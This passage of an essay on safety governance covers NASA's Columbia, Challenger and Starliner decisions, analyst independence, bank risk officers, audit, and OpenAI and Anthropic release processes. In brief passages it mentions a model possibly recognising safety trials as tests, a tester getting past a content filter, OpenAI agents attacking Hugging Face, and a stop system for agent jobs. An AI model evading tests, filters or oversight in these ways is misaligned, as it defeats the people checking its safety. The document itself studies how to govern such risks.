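After the Challenger accident, NASA created a safety office at headquarters that reported directly to the agency's administrator. The office still existed when Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. The next day, engineers reviewing film of the launch saw a large piece of foam from the fuel tank hit the left wing. No camera showed the impact clearly, so they asked a manager to look into getting military images of the shuttle in orbit.

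According to the accident board's account, republished by Spaceflight Now, contractors' engineers estimated the damage with a formula called Crater, which earlier tests had calibrated on debris of about three cubic inches. The foam that hit the wing was up to 640 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the wing's heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted the result because Crater had overestimated damage in the tests and ignored the tiles' tougher lower layer. A similar formula for the carbon panels on the wing's leading edge predicted that debris would go through at angles above 15 degrees, and one simulated path had the foam striking at 21 degrees. Because that formula was based on tests with ice, the engineers judged that the lighter foam wouldn't penetrate. Each judgement was plausible on its own, but nobody fully explained to the managers how much the assessment depended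 on them.

NASA staff made three separate requests for images. *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* (Wald and Schwartz, 2003) reported that Linda Ham, who led the mission management team, knew of none of them. Ham said she had heard somebody wanted images but couldn't find out who. NASA officially withdrew one informal request, and a senior headquarters official turned down an Air Force agency's offer to help.

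When engineers asked for images of possible damage to the space shuttle Columbia, managers wanted to know whether the images were required, which the engineers couldn't show without seeing the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) observed that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had been expected to do before the Challenger launch in 1986. Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, wrote an email calling the refusal to seek images wrong and close to irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it.

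The engineers presented their analysis on slides, and the title of the most important one suggested that test data showed the formula overstated damage. The fact that the foam was far larger than anything in the tests appeared in small type, below several levels of bullet points. Most managers on Ham's team heard only a short spoken summary and treated the strike as a matter for repairs after landing. The board thought that a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that lives were at risk, and it criticised NASA's habit of using slides instead of technical papers. By the standards of Directive 203, the slide presented a judgement as if it were evidence and made the most important assumption hard to find.

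Ham had told her team on 21 January that there wasn't much they could do about any damage, in which case images could not have helped the crew. The board's investigators later worked out that NASA might have been able to send another shuttle, Atlantis, to rescue the crew, or have them attempt a makeshift repair, though both plans were very risky. Because nobody had listed these options, managers saw little reason to find out how bad the damage was. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, and its seven astronauts died.

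The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised NASA's safety staff for staying silent when their job was to provide checks and balances. Many of them depended on funding from the programmes they were meant to check. The safety office NASA created after the Challenger accident had improved the formal structure, but it didn't get engineers' doubts to anyone who would act on them.

### NASA's reforms after Columbia

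The board recommended a technical authority with independent funding and control over technical requirements and all exceptions to them. NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. These officials work alongside each programme but report through their own chain of command, so a programme manager can't silence them by declaring an issue closed. In 2003 NASA also opened the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which runs its own tests and analyses on high-risk problems, using specialists from across the agency, industry and universities.

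NASA's dissent procedure distinguishes between people who disagree with a decision but are willing to support it and those who aren't. Those who aren't can file a formal dissent, which goes to the next level of management and, if necessary, to the administrator. Both sides write it up together, setting out the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and what each recommends. Writing it jointly prevents one side from presenting a weak version of the other's argument. McNamara used much the same method to settle the calculations on missile defence.

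In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still come off the parts of the fuel tank that engineers hadn't redesigned. Administrator Michael Griffin decided to launch anyway. The two men put their objections on record but didn't appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, which is weak evidence that Griffin was right. Unlike Moore in 1986, Griffin knew who disagreed and why. In early 2009 doubts about a fuel valve did change a decision. A piece of a valve had broken off on an earlier flight, so NASA kept Discovery on the ground for about a month while engineers did more tests.

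### Starliner

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner carried two astronauts to the space station on its first crewed flight. Helium leaked, and five thrusters failed on the approach, though four recovered in time for docking. NASA had to decide whether to bring the astronauts home in Starliner or keep them on the station until they could return in SpaceX's Dragon. In tests, a Teflon part swelled with heat and restricted the flow of propellant. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) reports that engineers still couldn't predict how much use the thrusters would withstand.

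SpaceNews reported that an informal poll in August found some staff in favour of a crewed return, some against it, and others who thought more data could persuade them. Nobody had filed a formal dissent, because there was no recommendation yet to oppose. NASA (2024) said that dissenters could present their case at an agency-level review with senior officials from outside the programme. At that review, on 24 August, every organisation NASA polled supported an uncrewed return. Announcing the decision, NASA (2024) said that the "uncertainty and lack of expert concurrence" did not meet its safety requirements. The agency treated disagreement among experts as a reason to choose the safer option, the opposite of what it did with Challenger.

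Starliner landed without a crew in September, and one of its thrusters failed on the way down. Officials said at the time that none of the problems would have prevented a safe return, because a backup thruster worked. Investigators later concluded that if the backup had failed too, a crew would have died. The two statements are consistent, but the second better shows how close the decision was.

In September 2024 NASA's programme manager, Steve Stich, acknowledged tension in the discussions about Starliner and told reporters that the teams had been "very split", according to Inverse (2024). He said he wouldn't call the debate heated or a "yelling screaming kind of meeting". The investigators' report, which NASA published in February 2026, gives a much worse picture of how people handled disagreement that summer. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes some of the 66 interviews behind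 it. One person recalled yelling, and another called it probably the ugliest environment they had worked in. Some felt they had to show that Starliner was unsafe, although Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. The meetings had no published agenda, so people went to all of them in case managers made the decision at one.

*NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reproduces a passage reporting that staff thought the Starliner programme's leaders had formed a position before hearing everyone, and that many stopped speaking up. The technical authorities felt that the leaders undervalued or ignored their advice. More senior governance bodies had to intervene before the programme did extra analysis. SpaceQ (2026) lists other findings, including unclear decision authority and selective sharing of data.

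NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency had let its wish to have two companies that could carry astronauts influence engineering decisions. This also affected decisions before Starliner's crewed launch. Thrusters had failed on both of the spacecraft's uncrewed test flights, but NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the overheating. The investigators concluded that this mischaracterised how severe the risk was. NASA already had the technical authorities and the dissent procedure, but they didn't stop it from putting two people on the spacecraft.

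The agency-level review and the outside intervention probably changed the decision on how to bring the crew home. Without them, the programme's leaders might well have got the crewed return they favoured. Having Dragon available was at least as important, because it gave the reviewers a safer option. It's hard to credit the formal dissent procedure with the change, because the final poll was unanimous. Some people may have objected early because they knew they could file a dissent later, but the interviews suggest that many didn't find it easy to object. A dissent procedure is of limited use if managers punish disagreement in earlier meetings.

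### A release memo at an AI developer

The table shows what a memo might contain for the invented company in the earlier example. The costs are the expected losses calculated there, and the rest is made up.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to give the model to every paying customer on 1 March. The chief executive decides by 22 February. |
| Expected cost of each option | Release now: $200 million. Staged release: $140 million. Test for 30 days: $77.5 million. Withhold: $300 million. |
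| Evidence | The release version refused in all 1,000 trials. Without its filter, the same model wrote working attacks. |
| Judgement | There is a 10% chance of a serious flaw in the filter. The plausible range is 3–25%, and testing is the best option throughout it. |
| Confidence | Low. The company has few past launches to compare, and the unit doesn't know how often the model recognised the trials as tests. |
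| Assumption that matters most | The 30-day test would catch 80% of flaws. Below about 48%, staged release is better. |
| Missing evidence | The unit asked for logs of employees' use and did not receive them. |
| Dissent | "I got past an earlier filter twice and don't understand why the fix works. I'd test for 60 days." Signed by a named tester. |
| Recommendation | Test for 30 days, counting the company's lost revenue in full. |
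| Reopen the decision if | The builders change the model or filter, or somebody publishes a way around the filter. |
| Decision-maker | Option chosen, reason, reply to the dissent, signature and date. |

The memo should include a tester's objection even if it has no probability attached. People often notice that something is wrong before they can measure it. In 2025, some testers told OpenAI that a GPT-4o update felt slightly off, and Roger Boisjoly couldn't quantify his concern about the Challenger's O-rings before the 1986 launch. Analysts can note how much evidence supports the objection and how much work it would take to check, but they shouldn't edit it. Builders should be able to attach a reply, which analysts can also annotate but not edit.

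Long before any launch, the company should also adopt the burden of proof used in safety cases, so that missing evidence counts against a release. Nobody can prove a model completely safe, and withholding a useful one also does harm, so the standard should be the level of risk the company has already said it will accept.

The memo should go directly to the decision-maker with the full analysis attached. Managers in between should be able to comment on it but not replace it with a summary. At the meeting, the decision-maker should ask each analyst and tester by name for their view, and give their own last. At the end of the Challenger call, a manager asked the whole group whether anyone disagreed, and Boisjoly, who was still on the line in Utah, said nothing.

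## What makes analysts inside a company independent

Even if a memo reaches the decision-maker unaltered, it can be too mild because the analysts who wrote it depend on that person for their next promotion. Companies often respond by declaring the unit independent. That claim is impossible to verify, unlike who can fire the unit's head, who sets its budget and who decides what it studies.

### Seven things to check

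| Part | What to look up | How a company can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | Whether the board must agree to hire or fire the head | Leave the post empty, or merge the unit into another team |
| Reporting line | Who writes the head's performance review | Keep the line on paper, but let a research executive run the unit day to day |
| Budget | Who controls the unit's staff and computing power | Freeze hiring, or put its tests at the back of the queue |
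| Pay and equity | Whether bonuses depend on launches, and how much stock analysts own | Mark analysts down for poor "collaboration" |
| Careers | Where earlier analysts went next | Promote the agreeable ones |
| Agenda | Whether the unit can start a study nobody asked for | Send so many urgent requests that it has no time to |
| Access to the board | How often the head meets directors without executives present | Edit the papers first, or allow ten minutes at the end |

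The power to dismiss the head of the analysis team matters most, because a company can get around the other protections by replacing the person who uses them. Requiring the board's consent to a dismissal helps only if the rule also covers reorganisations and long vacancies. Rules can't entirely replace a powerful supporter, as the Pentagon's systems analysts found when Robert McNamara left.

Computing power is often the scarcest resource at an AI developer. If analysts have to wait behind training runs, the people building the model effectively choose which tests finish before launch. For a similar reason, the Columbia inquiry wanted NASA's technical authority to have its own funding.

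Pay is harder to fix because AI companies give staff so much stock. If an analyst owns $2 million of it and postponing a launch would lower the company's value by 3%, the analyst would lose $60,000. If the delay also reduces by one percentage point the chance of an accident that would halve the company's value, the analyst's expected gain from that is only $10,000. The accident might harm the public far more than shareholders, but the share price doesn't include the harm to the public. Paying analysts entirely in cash would remove the problem for new hires, but it would be expensive because rivals offer stock. It wouldn't help with people who transfer from the builders' teams and keep the shares they have already earned.

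Access to the board does little for analysts if the board is weak. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and some of them then had to resign after protests from inside and outside the company. The directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information. Schuett uses the case to show how much it can matter when a board lacks information, but says it is hard to tell whether internal auditors would have changed anything.

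### What a small bias does to advice

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how an adviser's bias damages advice. The adviser knows something that the decision-maker doesn't, and can say anything without penalty. The adviser tells the truth if their interests match, can credibly give only a rough answer if their interests differ somewhat, and can say nothing useful if they differ too much. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture illustrates the last case with an employer who asks applicants how good they are at the job and always hears that they are good.

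In the usual worked example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here, that number represents the safety of a new model, where 1 is the safest. The decision-maker wants the breadth of the release to match that number. The adviser wants the release to be broader by a fixed amount b, the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual breadth and the breadth it wants.

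The adviser can't credibly report an exact number. If the decision-maker believed it, the adviser would add b to the true number. The decision-maker would expect this and subtract b, so the adviser would add more. The adviser can credibly report only that the truth lies within a range, and the decision-maker then acts on the midpoint of that range. When the truth is on the border between two ranges, the adviser must have no preference between the two reports, which makes each range 4b wider than the one below it. With N ranges, the extra widths add up to 2N(N − 1)b, which must be less than 1 for the ranges to fit.

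If b is 0.05, three ranges fit, because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, which is below 1, but four would need 1.2. The three ranges run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1. If b is 0.25, two ranges would need exactly 1, which leaves no width for the lower one, so the adviser has only one message and the decision-maker learns nothing from it.

So a bias equal to a twentieth of the scale reduces a continuous measurement to three grades at most. Three grades still reduce the decision-maker's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.016. But they aren't equally informative, because "safe" covers more than half the scale and "dangerous" only about an eighth. A decision-maker should therefore ask an adviser who is eager to launch for much more detail about good news than about bad. For an adviser who always wants delay, such as a safety analysis unit that objects to everything, the widths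 are reversed, so warnings carry less information than reassurance.

Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, advice becomes more informative as the adviser's and decision-maker's preferences become more similar. That is a reason to protect analysts from the builders' incentives, but informative advice doesn't guarantee good decisions. If the chief executive is as eager to launch as the builders, an equally eager analyst can be completely candid with the chief executive, and the company will still release too much. The analysts' interests need to be close to those of someone who takes harm to the public seriously, which is one argument for giving analysts a route to the board.

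The model also assumes that the decision-maker can't check what the adviser says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with an older alternative, in which evidence is verifiable and advisers can withhold it but can't lie. Under that alternative, a suspicious decision-maker can treat a missing transcript as bad news, which gives anyone with a good transcript a reason to show it. Access to raw evidence can therefore make up for some lack of independence, but not all of it, because the estimates that matter most in a release decision, such as how much harm a flaw would do, are judgements that no transcript can confirm.

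### One neutral analyst or two opposed advocates

A decision-maker can also consult several biased advisers. *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* (Lu, 2017) extends the model to this case and finds it desirable to consult advisers with small and opposite biases, although even they don't reveal everything.

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) make a stronger case for partisans in *Advocates*. They focus on how to get people to look for evidence. Nobody can easily observe how hard an analyst searched, so the analyst's reward tends to depend on the decision that follows.

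Suppose a company plans a staged release by default. Good evidence of safety would change the plan to a full release, and good evidence of danger would change it to no release. If both turn up, they cancel out and the plan stands. An analyst who searches for either kind of evidence has a 60% chance of finding it. The analyst gets credit only when the findings change the plan. Searching for one kind changes the plan 60% of the time. Searching for both changes it only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. A neutral analyst would therefore search for only one kind, since the second search adds work and lowers the chance of credit.

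Two advocates don't have this conflict, because each searches for evidence for a different side and gets a reward if that side wins. When the other advocate is searching, an advocate wins 24% of the time by searching and never wins without searching. A large enough reward therefore keeps both searching, and the decision-maker gets the results of both searches. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that reward the information itself as well as the decision, and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

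At an AI developer, the builders already act as advocates for the launch, and they have more people and computing power than anyone who might argue against it. But making the analysis unit their opponent would be a mistake, because advocates have reasons to hide what hurts their case, and neither side gains much by inventing a better third option, which is a large part of the unit's job. A company could keep the unit neutral and, for major releases, ask one analyst to write the strongest case against the builders' plan. That analyst should get credit for what they find even if the launch goes ahead.

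### Evidence from banks

The best statistics on whether independent risk staff make a difference come from banks. Most large banks now have a chief risk officer, who heads the staff that monitor and challenge risk-taking.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) scored the risk functions of just over 70 large US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was among its five best-paid executives, earned nearly as much as the chief executive, or worked with a board risk committee that met often. Banks with high scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, measured by how much their shares fell on their worst days. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

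*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined whom chief risk officers reported to in US banks. Share returns and return on equity in 2007–2008 were significantly less bad at banks where the chief risk officer reported directly to the board instead of the chief executive. Standard good-governance measures, such as board independence, mostly had no detectable link to performance or were associated with worse performance.

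In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin followed 157 banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that appointing a chief risk officer was associated with larger holdings of new, complex derivatives of the kind that did great damage in the financial crisis. They offer two explanations. Many risk officers saw their job as getting the best return for a given amount of risk, and the new derivatives seemed to provide it. Traders also policed themselves less once somebody else was responsible for risk. The second could easily happen at an AI developer if engineers ship a weaker filter because they expect the analysts to catch any problem.

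These findings can all be true because Pernell and colleagues studied whether a bank had a chief risk officer at all, while Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured how much standing that officer had. A bank could satisfy its regulators by appointing a powerless risk officer and take more risk as a result.

None of the three studies assigned risk officers to banks at random, so selection could explain a lot. A cautious board might both give its risk officer a high rank and avoid bad mortgages, and the effect of the board's caution would then be mistaken for the officer's. In the other direction, a bank that already planned to trade more derivatives might hire a risk officer to prepare for it. Ellul and Yerramilli also compared banks with themselves over time, which removes the effect of differences that never change, but not of a new chief executive who promotes the risk officer and sells the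 risky assets in the same year.

The bank evidence also covers narrower outcomes than an AI developer would need. Share returns measure what shareholders lost, and a bank can protect its shareholders while passing losses to customers or taxpayers. The evidence makes it fairly likely that rank and a direct line to the board help, and quite likely that a title alone doesn't. It gives no useful estimate of how much a safety analysis unit would reduce the risk from an AI model.

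### HBOS and Silicon Valley Bank

HBOS, a British bank that needed a rescue in 2008, dismissed its head of regulatory risk, Paul Moore, in 2004. He later told Parliament that he had warned of an out-of-control sales culture, and that the bank had replaced him with a sales manager who had never worked in risk. HBOS denied dismissing him because of his warnings. Its auditor, KPMG, investigated and cleared the bank, but KPMG was not an ideal judge because it earned fees from HBOS.

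In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards called the risk function a major weakness of HBOS. It found that successive risk directors lacked experience in risk, had less standing than the heads of the lending divisions, and knew that their best chances of promotion were elsewhere in the bank. The corporate lending division alone lost about £25 billion. Moore had complained mostly about sales to ordinary customers, so listening to him might not have saved HBOS. A risk director with more standing might have been better able to question the corporate loans.

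Silicon Valley Bank's chief risk officer gave up the role in April 2022, and the bank didn't fill it until around the end of the year. Interest rates rose quickly in those months, and the bank's large holdings of long-term bonds lost value. It failed in March 2023. The bank had bought most of the bonds before the vacancy, so the vacancy didn't cause the exposure. But the Federal Reserve's review found that in 2022 the bank responded to a breach of its interest-rate limit by changing the assumptions in its model, which lowered the measured risk without reducing the real risk. A chief risk officer should contest a change like that. Senior managers' bonuses also didn't depend on any measure of risk.

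Both cases lacked what US bank supervisors called "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency made it the guiding principle of their 2011 guidance on the mathematical models that banks use. According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Whatever its current force for banks, the guidance never applied to AI developers, and it is useful here only as a definition.

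HBOS's risk directors fell short on all three. An AI developer could meet two of them and still fail, for example if it hired excellent researchers and paid them well but ignored their objections. Influence can be checked by counting how often an analyst's objection changed a test, a safeguard or a launch plan. If two years of memos changed nothing, either the people building the system made no mistakes or the analysts' challenges were ineffective.

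### Internal audit

A unit's head may not notice, or want to admit, that the unit has lost its independence, but internal auditors could check. In Schuett's proposal for AI developers, auditors would attend meetings, interview people and read documents to examine whether staff follow the company's safety framework in substance or only in form. They could also receive complaints from whistleblowers. An engineer whose manager threatens to fire them for objecting to a launch could go to the auditors, who can take the complaint to the board without making dangerous technical details public.

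Schuett sets out three limits to his proposal. First, audits add friction, and finding a flaw might delay a release by weeks or months. Schuett thinks such a delay may still be in the company's interest, and notes that Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Second, senior managers can gain control of the auditors through informal influence, even if the auditors are formally independent. Third, the benefits depend on who does the work, and few candidates know both auditing and AI. He therefore wants outside auditors as well and, eventually, regulation.

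The second limit also applies to the analysis unit. If auditors are added, managers would have to capture two groups instead of one, which is harder but still quite possible if the same executive influences both groups' pay.

Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff the audit function. An in-house team knows the company, stays long enough to see whether managers fix the problems it finds, and can review sensitive material without sending it elsewhere. But outsiders may doubt that the company can audit itself impartially. A fully outsourced team starts quickly and looks more independent, but the company has to share secrets with it. It also knows less about how the company works in practice and may want to sell the company consulting services. Monzo, a British bank, began with an outsourced function in 2018, then shared the work, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

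Gomez and colleagues favour the shared arrangement, in which an employee runs the function and brings in outside specialists for particular audits. The employee can keep the most sensitive material inside the company, but those involved have to agree who is responsible for each finding. This arrangement seems right for auditing an analysis unit, because the evidence includes confidential memos and pay records, and because a visible outsider makes it harder for a chief executive to suppress the result.

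They also want cooling-off periods, so that nobody audits a safeguard they recently helped to design. Internal auditors commonly use one year. Gomez and colleagues cite a pace of about one major model every 110 days, so a one-year period would keep an engineer who joined the unit out of decisions about their old work for about three releases. That would be difficult for a small unit, because the newest recruits often know the safeguards best. These recruits can still explain the safeguards to the colleagues who write the assessment.

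Audits also take too long for auditors to check each release memo before a launch. High-risk areas usually get an audit once a year, and a reorganisation can make the findings obsolete within weeks. A quick review that offers only limited assurance takes six to eight weeks, according to Gomez and colleagues. Auditors can instead check reporting lines, budgets and careers, which change more slowly, and do a quick review whenever the company moves the unit.

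### A separate unit, or safety staff among the builders

In July 2026, OpenAI moved its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was VP of Research and Safety. It was the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organisation under a research leader, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head.

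In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied the report, and a spokesperson said that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the claim and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team.

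When Constantin (2026) added the denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* on 18 August, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Constantin notes that both sides describe separate senior people in charge of separate risks. The two sides disagree about whether a Preparedness team still connects those people, and outsiders can't settle that from a spokesperson's statement and unnamed sources. The work clearly continued, since in August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced preliminary evidence that the coming Astra model might meet the Critical cyber threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework.

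Constantin reports that OpenAI described its changes as streamlining before a stock-market listing. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said they would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", as quoted in Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

Integrating safety staff with the people who build the model is a good reason to change who assesses catastrophic risk, while streamlining is a weak one. Safety staff who sit with the builders hear about a new training run when someone proposes it. They can fix a problem the same afternoon, and they learn which of the model's odd behaviours matter. A separate unit tends to hear about runs late, and engineers may treat it as an obstacle to get around.

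Integration becomes a problem when someone has to deliver bad news about a colleague's project to a boss who wants it finished. Dividing the work by subject can also hide the total risk. If each of five specialists correctly reports a 1% chance of a serious failure in their own area, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is about 5%. Even if each specialist finds 1% acceptable, someone still has to decide whether 5% is acceptable. Constantin similarly writes that no single team now has the whole picture, though this is the part of Constantin's account that OpenAI disputes.

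Brockman also admitted in August that the company had underestimated its models' real-world cyber capabilities, as its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face had shown. The attack came in mid-July, before the alleged date of the Preparedness team's reported breakup, so the company made the underestimate while the team still had its old structure. Critics linked the two, but the underestimate is better evidence that a dedicated team can be wrong than that dispersing one does harm. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* acknowledges that the order of events doesn't prove a connection, and asks who now makes these estimates and whether that person can stop a launch. OpenAI had not answered when the article appeared.

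Turnover may affect analysts' independence as much as structure does. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four senior departures from safety, alignment and ethics posts, including Heidecke and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. Earlier that year, OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The departures don't show that anyone suppressed their advice. But their successors have to learn which past estimates were wrong and which builders' assurances to trust, often just before the next launch.

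A developer can use different arrangements for different safety staff. Most should work alongside the people building the model, because most safety work is making the model safer. The few who compare release options for the decision-maker should work separately, under someone with no responsibility for research or products. They need information from the embedded staff, who in turn need someone who can pass on their concerns without fearing for a project.

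### Minimum protections

The evidence supports a fairly short list:

- The board approves the appointment or dismissal of the unit's head, and any reorganisation that would change whom the head reports to.
- The head meets directors without other executives at least every quarter, and can ask for an urgent meeting.
- A named deputy takes over with full powers on the day the head leaves.
- No analyst's bonus depends on launches or revenue, and nobody who builds the model decides an analyst's pay or promotion.
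- The unit has a yearly budget for staff and computing power that the builders can't reduce, and spends part of it on studies it chooses itself.
- Analysts who come from the builders' teams wait a year before assessing their own earlier work.
- Auditors check these arrangements every year, and again after any reorganisation, and report to the board.

The bank statistics are most relevant to the first two protections, though selection may account for some of the benefit. The HBOS case supports the rule on promotion and the Silicon Valley Bank case supports the one on deputies, but two failed banks can't show how often healthy ones ignored the same rules. The budget, cooling-off and audit rules rest mainly on the professional practice and reasoning described above. They are still worth adopting, since all seven protections together would cost a large developer very little compared with a single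 delayed launch. The largest gap in the list is analysts' equity. A developer could at least tell the board how much stock each analyst owns, so that directors know what an analyst advising for or against a delay stands to lose.

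## Who decides on a release, and what power the analysts have

Job security lets analysts say what they think, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. Their effect on a release also depends on whether the decision-maker has to hear them, answer them in writing, wait for them or obey them.

### From consultation to veto

A right to be consulted is the weakest of these powers and the quickest to use. The executive hears the analysts, then decides. Analysts can raise even a vague doubt, because doing so doesn't stop the release. But if the executive keeps launching anyway, the analysts may stop raising doubts after a few releases. The executive takes the blame when a launch goes wrong, but can truthfully say that the company consulted its safety staff, even if the staff objected.

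If analysts have a right to a written answer, the executive must reply to each of their objections and give reasons. This takes perhaps a day. It helps because the executive has to look for a reason that would still seem acceptable after an accident, and sometimes none exists. The written exchange also records who knew what. But analysts may start raising objections to protect themselves, and if every memo contains thirty, the executive's staff will answer with stock phrases. The right should therefore cover only objections that could change the decision.

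A hold lets analysts stop a release until the builders meet a stated condition or someone more senior lifts it. In the invented example used earlier, each day of delay costs $1 million and a flawed model does $2 billion of harm after full release. A ten-day hold would cost $10 million, so the unit could impose 200 of them for every serious flaw it caught and still break even. Analysts can also impose a hold when they are unsure, because they only have to claim that the question is worth ten days. They will be blamed for the delay, but anyone who lifts the hold becomes responsible for the release. The Pentagon's operational testers have a narrow version of this power, because full production of a major weapon can't begin until they report.

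If the analysts have a veto, nobody can overrule them, so they become decision-makers. They can no longer report a 10% chance of a serious flaw without everyone asking whether they intend to block the launch. Builders have a strong reason to tell them less, and launches can turn into negotiations. A veto also shifts blame to the analysts, because if a model they allowed does harm, the chief executive can point out that safety staff approved it.

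### OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on releases. Its members are leaders from across the company who have other jobs, so it isn't a separate analysis unit. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

The committee has more power than the group. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee and the full board can hold a release until the company has addressed their safety concerns. Analysts don't have this power. Company leadership briefs the committee on the evaluations for major releases, so directors may first hear about a problem from people who want to launch. OpenAI also promised the committee regular contact with its safety and security teams, which is more useful if those teams can initiate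 it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, adds that if a model's residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, the company doesn't deploy it until further safeguards have reduced the risk enough. OpenAI has to write down why it accepts the remaining risk, drawing on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts "as available and appropriate". The company itself judges what is acceptable, and it describes the judgement about thresholds as holistic, so the rule isn't an automatic veto. OpenAI has also treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. This is a better feature, because the burden of proof should be on showing that a model is below the threshold.

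These documents may not last long. In August 2026, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its main framework, much of which dated from 2023.

The most detailed decision process that OpenAI has published covers training. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases as something it was still working towards. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, sets out the sequence:

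1. The training team writes the safety case, which covers how it trains the model to behave, how it isolates the model and how it monitors it.
2. Someone else writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
3. The training team has to respond to the report.
4. Senior leaders review the case, and each of them can veto the run.

The reviewers are a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* also reports. Senior leaders responsible for a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The Safety and Security Committee can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. If anyone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI has to start a plan for pausing every affected run.

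The writer of the dissent report gets a written answer, and three executives each get a veto. If the executives judge independently, three vetoes will stop many more dangerous runs than one. Suppose each executive would spot a dangerous run 60% of the time and wrongly object to a sound run 5% of the time. At least one of them would then stop a dangerous run 93.6% of the time (1 − 0.4³) and a sound run 14.3% of the time (1 − 0.95³). If stopping a run took a majority vote, the figures would be 64.8% and 0.7%. But if all three rely on the same flawed document, they will tend to miss the same things, and the chance of stopping a dangerous run falls back towards 60%. The dissent report is therefore at least as important as the number of vetoes.

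*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, every OpenAI research job in which AI agents produced output had to be linked to an approved safety case. A central system called Control Room checks whether each job may continue, and it can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests. This makes a hold very hard to ignore, but it doesn't improve the safety cases. OpenAI had called full safety cases an aspiration only six weeks earlier, so some of the approved ones may be fairly basic.

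The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and exclude internal and external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers the later stages in less detail. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee.

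The word "may" makes the group's part in these reviews optional. It also means that OpenAI's head of safety, who on paper can veto a training run, has no published veto over releasing the finished model to the public, even though release could expose far more people to it.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees compliance with its safety policy. Under the versions of that policy in force from October 2024 to February 2026, this officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough, although the officer worked for the chief executive.

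The current policy relies more on written risk reports. According to GovAI, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report if Anthropic proceeds partly because it thinks a model adds little to the risk that other companies already create. The trust is a group of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic who can appoint some of the company's directors. Requiring both approvals is sensible because almost any release looks acceptable compared with those of a careless enough competitor. But the requirement also gives management a reason to argue instead that the total risk is acceptable, which doesn't need the same approval. GovAI suggests a simpler rule that would require the board to approve every model above a certain level of capability.

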